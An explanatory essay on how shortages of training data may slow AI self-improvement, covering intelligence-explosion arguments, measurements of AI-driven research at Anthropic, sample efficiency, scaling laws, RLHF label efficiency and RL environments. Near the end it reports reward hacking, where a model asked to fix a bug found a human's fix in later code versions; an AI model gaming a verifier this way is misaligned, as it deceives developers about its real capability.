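# How the need for data limits the speed at which AI systems can improve themselves

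## What does an AI system need in order to improve itself, and where does data come in?

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that make them or their successors more capable. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, a term that now refers to self-improvement in which each step comes faster than the last.

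AI systems could in principle write better AI software, design better chips, or build and run the factories that make chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes these as separate feedback loops and predicts that the software loop will start first, because the work is entirely virtual and produces results soonest. An acceleration in AI progress driven by software alone, without more computing hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion.

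Software in this sense includes data. Today's AI systems get nearly all their skill from data: text and code that people wrote, judgements about which answers are good, and records of what happened when somebody or something acted. Even a system with good ideas about training would need data to train its successor. A data bottleneck is a limit on progress caused by a lack of training data, rather than a lack of computing power or ideas.

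### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new Claude model it releases. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

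That is self-improvement on a small scale: the system proposes a change, runs it, judges the result, and keeps what works. At full scale, the change might be a new training method or a new mix of data, and running it means training a model, which is slow. Forethought put the time to train a new leading model at about three months in 2025, though adjusting a finished model takes much less time.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, write one turn as

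X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k); Φ(k) )

Here X(k) is version k of the thing being improved, Φ(k) is the feedback on it, and I(k) is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In Anthropic's test, X is the training program, Φ is the timings and check results, and I is Claude with its tools. Claude stays the same throughout. The loop closes only if the faster program helps to train the next Claude, and the next Claude is then better at finding speed-ups. Liu and colleagues stress that this last step is not automatic, because a fixed procedure can keep producing better systems without getting better at producing them.

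Information from outside enters this small loop in three places. Claude can write a plausible first edit only because it has already learned programming from examples, most of which came originally from human programmers. Anthropic's staff chose the goal and decided in advance what would count as success. The timings came from running the code on a real processor.

These inputs are easy to supply when the task is to speed up a short program, but that quickly gets harder with more ambitious tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents worked on an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap the strong model recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the performance reached by training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23%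 in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. For chip design, the third input is the hardest to supply because, as Forethought notes, hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

### How a model learns

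A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and code and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next word, or fragment of a word, a little better. If the model gave the actual next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −log p. The average loss over a large body of text is the pretraining loss, and e raised to that average is the perplexity. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

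Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures how well a model compresses the information in text, and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining produces the base model. If a base model is given half of a slow program, it will continue the program believably, but its training has not yet pushed it to make the program fast.

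A sample is one unit of experience that a system learns from. In pretraining it might be a sentence or a file of code, and in later training it might be one attempt at a task. Sample efficiency is how few samples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one learner learns a trick for saving memory after seeing it in ten programs and another needs ten thousand, the first is a thousand times as sample-efficient, at least for that trick.

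Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. It is training by trial and error, and Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and harmless assistant among the things it teaches. Four terms go with it:

- The policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model it is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next word given everything so far.
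- A rollout is one complete attempt: Claude reads the slow program, edits it, runs it and hands in a final version.
- The reward is a number that scores the attempt, for instance 1 if the new version passes the checks and doubles the speed, and 0 otherwise.
- The verifier is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded, in this case the correctness checks and the clock.

Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method, trains a model by comparing the rewards from several rollouts on the same program. If the model makes eight rollouts and two succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The method usually also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the words and commands in the two successful rollouts more probable and those in the six failures less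 probable. The model then repeats the process on the same program or another one.

The method depends on a verifier that can check thousands of answers with little effort. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, finds that capabilities have accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check correctness. This makes both fields well suited to RL. Developers package such tasks as RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or task sets with a built-in verifier. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares them to video games for AI models. In a Pokémon game, for instance, a model could catch creatures, fight and trade, collect points for the outcomes, and play again faster than anything in the real world allows.

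When real trials are slow, a world model may replace some of them. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action. Suppose each rewritten program took a week to run. A researcher could train a second network on past rewrites and their timings, then use it to estimate the speed of a new rewrite within moments. But the network needs real timings to learn from, and its estimate may be badly wrong for a rewrite unlike any in its training data.

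### Short of data, or short of computing power

Most training runs use both data and computing power, so a shortage of one is easy to confuse with a shortage of the other. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would relieve the shortage. A laboratory that wants to try ten times as many training methods needs roughly ten times the computing power for its experiments, but it can use the same text in every one, so more processors would solve its problem. Doubling its processors would not help a laboratory teach a model how technicians run the machines in a factory if nobody has recorded them doing it.

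Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, draws this line in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), but one of his cases is hard to classify. Some improvements in algorithms help only when developers also train with more computing power and more data. Davidson counts this as a computing bottleneck because hardware, by definition, grows slowly during a software intelligence explosion, so the problem would arise even with plenty of data. He also thinks it could very plausibly block such an explosion. The claim in his title is therefore narrower than it may look, since he can doubt that data would stop the process and still allow that computing power might.

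In practice companies convert one resource into the other. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, against tens of billions on computing, and cites guesses that about 20% of the computing goes into generating data. How far that conversion can go depends on what kind of data is missing. Davidson uses a breakdown that he credits to Herbie Bradley:

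- Quantity: more of what the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles, or more RL coding environments at the same level of difficulty.
- Quality: data that teaches the same skills at a higher standard. Expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems would count, and so would harder coding environments, or simply throwing out the bad material.
- Coverage: data on knowledge and skills that the existing collection lacks. A developer may own thousands of finished financial models in Excel and not one record of an analyst building one.

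The last example shows why it helps to distinguish the kinds. Collecting another ten thousand finished spreadsheets would increase the quantity of data, and selecting them carefully would raise the quality, but neither would show the order in which the analyst worked or what the analyst tried and deleted.

Davidson also distinguishes three phases in which a shortage of data could slow progress. In the first, which is under way, developers keep scaling up their systems until AI matches people at AI research. He marks the end of this phase as the point when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI developed after 2020. Code is plentiful, but data that shows good research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, is much scarcer. Developers might have to record researchers'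 screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

The second phase is the software intelligence explosion, which happens inside a data centre. By then AI systems would be inventing methods that no human tutorial, forum answer or codebase explains, so the human-written material they learned from would start to go out of date. In the third phase, broad deployment, AI spreads to thousands of particular jobs across the economy, and much of the relevant experience belongs to companies that may not want to share it. Davidson thinks, though sceptics disagree, that data shortages would slow the second phase without stopping it from accelerating.

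### How far the loop has closed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the rating scale comes from Epoch AI, that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, and that Claude ran no part of it fully autonomously.

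METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks assessing how fast Anthropic's AI research is accelerating for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can hardly check that finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating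 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

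Work inside companies is messier than the tasks in a test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI with the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is evidence against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements, but it is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as more than a day of ordinary research.

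Judgement is the weakest part of the self-improvement loop. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026. Since Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen poorly, the rise between models is more informative than either percentage. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The article gives a reason related to data: developers find RL harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow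 to confirm, and choosing a new research direction has both problems.

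## How much more data do AI systems need than people?

Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have taken in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading AI models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares these figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) and calls the difference close to a million-fold. That is near the top of the range his figures give, since ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times.

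Estimates of how many words a person takes in are uncertain, but not by enough to matter here. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses an estimate of 100 million words by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age.

Patel also gives the example of driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's roughly 16 years of physical experience, Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. His estimate fits Tesla better than Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, the roughly 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised system come to about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. Waymo's roughly 200 million driverless miles come to about 7 million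 hours, only 70 times as many, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both companies' models must also be small enough to run on a computer in the car, which increases the amount of data they need.

### Is the comparison fair?

Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, but each brain still has to form its own connections within a lifetime. He rejects the idea that people only look like fast learners because evolution did most of their training in advance, arguing that the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. He seems to count a full byte for each letter of DNA, but two bits are enough to encode four letters, which would reduce the total to about 0.75 gigabytes.

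This rules out the idea that people inherit a finished stock of knowledge, but a useful inherited bias can take little information to specify. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised the contents of a simple video game, for instance by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. Masking the main visual clues together raised the time people needed to finish from under two minutes to more than twenty. Players had been faster on the original version in large part because they already knew what to expect of ladders, spikes and keys. The experiment cannot separate what they inherited from what they learned as children, which should be counted as human data.

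Patel's stronger reply is that evolution does not explain why models still need more data than people after pretraining. An educated adult does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. A student tries a textbook problem once or twice, whereas group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, can take hundreds or thousands of rollouts per task.

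A second objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. The answer depends heavily on the unit used to measure data. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses up to adulthood, or tens to hundreds of tokens per waking second, which is still far less data than models receive. Measured in bits, a child receives more data than a model if the eyes send about 12 million bits a second to the brain. At that rate, a 12-year-old has received some 300 terabytes, compared with about 80 terabytes for a text collection of 40 trillion tokens.

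But Patel points out that most of those bits are repetitive, and that people born blind miss nearly all of them without being any less intelligent. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading, Patel adds, take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that raw volume isn't the explanation, but weaker evidence that words are enough, because blind and deaf people still touch things, move about, and see or hear the results of their actions.

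Current models do seem to learn less well without all of that. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small language models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard, taken from video recorded from the child's viewpoint. One model trained on all 2.8 million tokens chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On tests of how concepts relate and how the world works, it stayed at about 50%. Part of the problem is that 2.8 million tokens is a small amount even for a toddler. But models also learned less about meaning and the world from these transcripts than from dialogues that GPT-4 had written for the purpose, which suggests that transcripts leave out much of what makes family talk informative to a child.

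Some of the gap also reflects developers' choices. Internet text has been cheap, so they had little reason to use it sparingly. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as using fresh text. A company could therefore have used perhaps a quarter as much data with little loss. A leading model's token count shows how much data its developer used, which may be much more than it needed.

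### Would a bigger model close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, the brain's larger size may explain why people need less data than AI systems.

A formula from 2022 allows a rough test. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the work that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, described the pretraining loss as

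L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Their exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These are historical values for the models and text of that time, and a current laboratory would fit its own.

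1. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. For a fixed budget, the best balance between the two comes where a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.
2. At that point the size penalty is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data penalty, so together they come to 1.82 times the data penalty.
3. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, and the model can reach its old loss with a data penalty 1.82 times as large as before.
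4. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the model needs less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. Ten trillion tokens would shrink to about 1.2 trillion, which is still nearly 6,000 times as many as a person hears and reads.

However, this result applies to models with the best balance of parameters and data for their computing budget. Companies instead train smaller models on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with a tenth of the ideal parameters and ten times the ideal data, the same formula allows a saving of about 200 times, which would reduce a hundred trillion tokens to half a trillion. That saving is much larger than Patel's argument suggests, but half a trillion tokens is still 2,500 times the human figure.

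He also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. A and B cancel out, but the exponents matter a lot. If both were 0.1, the saving would be a thousandfold. So the calculation is strong evidence only if the exponents hold far outside the range where anyone has measured them.

### What has training on less data achieved?

The formula's prediction for unlimited parameters fails in small-scale tests with ordinary training methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be about Patel's figure for a person. Repeating the text too often made the loss start rising again because the model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training text. Making the model bigger also stopped helping after a point, and the version with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than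 the one with 600 million.

Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero and discourages overfitting. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, and the trend pointed to 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best standard run. The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. The estimated loss with unlimited models of unlimited size was 3.17, which the standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much data to reach. That estimate relies on two successive extrapolations, but an ensemble of five actual models, with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss that would have taken the standard method 3.75 times as much data.

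Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain mathematically why ensembling works. A model that trains for too long on the same text picks up errors partly by chance. A second model picks up different errors, so averaging the two cancels some of them, and both can train for longer before they start to get worse. When data is fixed, the theory implies that extra computing power should go into additional models at least as fast as into longer training.

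In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took this further with 100 million tokens and a model of 1.8 billion parameters. To avoid the waste of training every member of an ensemble from scratch, they saved a snapshot of the model every two passes through the text. After each snapshot they sharply raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to push the model towards a different solution. They also trained later snapshots partly to match the probabilities that the previous one gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. Finally, they used some held-out text to weight the snapshots. After 960 passes in total, the combined model did as well as a simple public training program would have done with 12.9 times the data. Measured by the average score on three question-answering tests, the gain was 16 times. A plain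 ensemble of eight models had already reached about 10 times on the first measure, so the new techniques added only the increase from there to 12.9.

A child has heard roughly a hundred million tokens by about age ten. With all this computing, training on that much text reached a final loss of 2.987. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The combined model answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

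Gains in data efficiency may be larger when the model has already been trained. Kim and colleagues gave a small existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% scored by a single model trained on all 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Some of the improvement came from correcting the original training settings. Changing only the number of examples processed before each update raised the 4-billion-token score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

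These are large improvements for a couple of years' work, and Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that they would hold with more data. Nobody has shown that they hold in a model as large as the leading ones. Developers will have more reason to try, since by Kim and colleagues' figures the computing power spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text grows about 3%.

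### Are models learning more from each word?

Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years. That seems hard to reconcile with the usual estimates of "algorithmic progress", according to which the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year. In a 2026 review of these estimates for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

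Those estimates measure computing power, though, and a model can save computing power while using more data. The main practical lesson of the Chinchilla work, for example, was that developers had been making their models too big and should train smaller ones on more text. Doing so raised capability per unit of computing power but, if anything, lowered sample efficiency.

Ho also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10-fold each year, the later model's training would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Part of the explanation is that some inventions help more as models grow. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, the advantage of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over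 its predecessor rose from 6.3 times to 26 times as the computing budget grew 30-fold. Better text may explain the rest. Ho and his co-authors once tried to split past gains into needing less data and needing fewer parameters. They attributed most of the gains to needing less data, but small changes to the method could reverse that result. Even a reliable split would not have shown whether the gains came from better learning methods or better text.

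In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better training data explains most of the improvement credited to algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to training data chosen to suit the tasks people test models on. He admits that he has no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data to see which change matters more.

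*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by Patel and Jerry Han, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. But the models were very small, and small models probably benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. The tests also favoured a certain kind of text. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on the simpler web collection from 2019.

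Hans Gundlach found that data played a smaller role in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). He studied a public contest to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible on a fixed set of text, and estimated that efficiency there had improved about 1.6 times a year since GPT-2. Some of the techniques work only on models of that size. He agrees that newer datasets made training much more efficient, but attributes much of this gain to how developers used the text, since GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times over.

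*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, gives a rough estimate of what made the cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fall from $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 now. It attributes the 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), better use of the hardware (2.5) and better data (8). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, stresses that he is no expert on training language models.

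| Estimate | Period | Gain from better data | Gain from better learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 12.0 times | 3.7 times |
| Byrnes | 2019–2026 | about 8 times | about 5 times |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | 2–4 times, for quality alone | about 30 times |

The three estimates of how much learning methods have improved differ by nearly a factor of ten, and all come from small models. Even the highest figure is a saving in computing power, so the saving in data could be smaller. It seems safe to say that learning methods have improved, but more slowly than the headline rates suggest. At this pace, a gap of a factor of many thousands would take a long time to close, unless automated researchers find a much more efficient learning algorithm, as Forethought's Davidson expects them to.

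### Learning within a conversation

All of this concerns training, which changes the model's parameters. A model can also learn from information in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar piece of software, a good model can often use the software correctly after that one reading, as an experienced programmer might. So the claim that AI needs thousands of times more data than people applies to how models acquire their general abilities, and it can be quite wrong for a new task that resembles what they already know.

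But what a model learns during a session does not last. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel describes writing essays with a language model. Its first suggestions are bad and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs it has picked up his preferences and becomes useful, but it loses them when the session ends. Mowshowitz answers that Patel could do far more with his tools to get around this. Saved notes and examples do help, but somebody has to write them and the model has to reread them every session, whereas a human assistant would have got better at the job.

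### Why inefficiency may not matter commercially

Patel explains why AI companies can afford to train models that learn so inefficiently by imagining a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that training, because the student would be old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI company can use thousands of processors to get through the reading in months, and every copy of the finished model has the skill. If a billion people use the model, a $1 billion training run costs one dollar per user.

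This works best for tasks that many people share. Programmers, analysts and accountants spend much of their time on common tasks, and a company can collect examples of those once and sell the skill many times. Patel thinks AI companies' revenues already show how much that is worth. He is less sure about jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than now. The economics are also worse for knowledge that only one firm needs, such as how its own machines behave or why its staff abandoned a method last year. That firm has to pay the whole cost of gathering the data, and a new employee may learn the same thing in a week.

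## How much human judgement does training need, and can it be made to go further?

Developers can collect trillions of words of text, but they have to pay for most of the human judgements they use. A program can check whether code runs, but the usual test of a summary or a piece of advice is whether a person finds it good. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of rollouts, which is too many for people to read. Developers therefore train a second model to predict what people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

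Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe the standard three stages:

1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate them. The result is the reference policy.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score, r.
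3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second stage relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it gives to the choices people made. If a person picks an answer to which the model had given a 27% chance, the adjustment raises that answer's score and lowers the other answer's. Because the score depends on what an answer contains, the adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers that nobody has compared.

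In the third stage, the policy is trained to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily to penalise that movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that happened to score highly.

### How much information does a choice carry?

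A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 200,000 choices carry at most 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, about the size of 4,000 words of plain text. The real amount is usually smaller. If the reward model can already predict a choice with 95% confidence, the choice carries less than 0.3 bits on average. If the person has no preference and picks at random, the choice carries no information about what people want. So the most useful questions are those on which the person has a firm opinion that the reward model can't yet predict.

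The ability to write or program is too complex to fit into 25 kilobytes. The model learned those skills in pretraining, and people's recorded choices, which researchers call labels, mainly steer it towards some of the behaviours it can already produce. This helps to explain why RLHF works with so few labels.

A demonstration, meaning an example of somebody doing the task, carries far more information than a choice between two answers. For a model with a perplexity of 8, each token carries about three bits, so a 2,000-token answer carries about 6,000. But much of that information concerns the writer's wording, and writing an answer takes much longer than choosing between two.

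### Asking better questions

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested how far better questions could reduce the number of labels needed. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote answers and the team obtained a choice between two of them. They then measured the trained model's win rate on 1,000 new prompts, which is the average probability that its answer would be chosen over the original model's.

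They tried four methods:

- Offline RLHF collects every choice on answers from the starting model, fits the reward model once, and then trains the policy against it.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 25,600 choices, trains a new reward model and policy on everything collected so far, and uses the new policy to write the next answers.
- Online RLHF updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.
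- Information-directed exploration does the same, but also selects which two answers to ask about.

With earlier online methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. In the team's basic update, the push on an answer is p − 1/2, where p is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, so the likely winner gets a positive push and the likely loser an equal negative one. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which it calls an "affirmative nudge", to both.

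The fourth method adds 100 small networks to the reward model to choose which pairs of answers to have judged. The networks start from different random settings and learn from the same choices, so their predictions tend to differ most where the data is too limited to determine the prediction. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and the method selects the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. If every network gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, the pair is a poor choice, because the networks agree and the variation is zero.

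One prompt was to say whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Only a choice between the second two answers would show what the person choosing thought of the comment.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 human choices to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. The researchers say earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported gains of 2 to 5 times. They also fitted a curve to each method's results and projected that a million choices with information-directed exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain.

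That projection needs much more caution than the tenfold result. A billion choices is 5,000 times as many as the team used in any run. The ratio also depends on how quickly the offline method levels off. If extra labels barely help that method, it needs an enormous number of them to match even a small improvement. On the team's rounded figures, doubling the labels in the new method helps as much as multiplying them by about 4.5 in the offline one. A laboratory that already refreshes its reward model during training would gain less than either figure suggests.

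The experiment replaced people with a simulator, a reward model that was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and that Google had trained on real human choices. The same simulator then scored the results, so the win rates show how well each method learned to produce responses that the simulator scores highly. Its choices also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with scores that never changed. Real people get tired, misread things and disagree with one another, and nobody has yet shown that the tenfold saving holds when they make the choices.

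Li and Yan analyse in theory how the choice of questions can go wrong, using a case with one good answer and two equally poor ones. An existing method explores answers whose quality is uncertain relative to a fixed reference, but draws both answers for each comparison from its current policy. If the good answer is that reference and does not come up early, the method can go on comparing the two poor answers with each other, which does not reduce the uncertainty about how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that this happens at least 16% of the time and can last exponentially long. They propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version instead. The guarantees cover a simplified problem with a short list of possible answers.

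A policy may also abandon a promising kind of answer after a few unlucky comparisons. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) record which kinds of comparison people have already made and give the policy a bonus for trying those that the record covers poorly.

All these methods save labels by making people part of the training loop. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one ends. If 64 people answer at once and take two minutes each, the rounds take about ten hours in total. A million choices would take about three weeks. These delays are tolerable for a training run that lasts months, but they would matter more if AI systems could otherwise finish the whole cycle in days.

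### Expert work and practice environments

People need little training to choose the better of two chatbot answers, but teaching a model to prepare accounts or review a contract takes people who can do the job. They contribute mainly in three ways. They write demonstrations for the model to imitate. They write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, so that a program or another model can mark each attempt. They also help build RL environments in which the model can practise.

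Demand for environments has grown with spending on reinforcement learning. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) attribute major recent gains in capability to laboratories using more computing power for reinforcement learning. For a January 2026 Epoch AI FAQ, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories about how the industry works.

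Suppose a laboratory wants a model to handle spreadsheets. Engineers build a working copy of Excel. An expert then writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw data, and supplies a reference solution for the verifier. A second expert may try the task without seeing the solution, to confirm that it is possible. Staff also run models on the task to see how often they succeed and whether they have found a way to cheat. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains just one task.

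Much of the effort goes into preventing cheating. In one case that Barber and Denain describe, a model asked to fix a bug could find a human programmer's fix in later versions of the same code. The interviewees consistently said that resistance to this kind of reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. Group relative policy optimisation learns from differences between rollouts, so a task that the model always fails or always passes provides no training signal. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a group of eight rollouts has a 15% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. One person suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. As the model improves, some existing tasks therefore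 stop being useful, and somebody has to supply harder ones.

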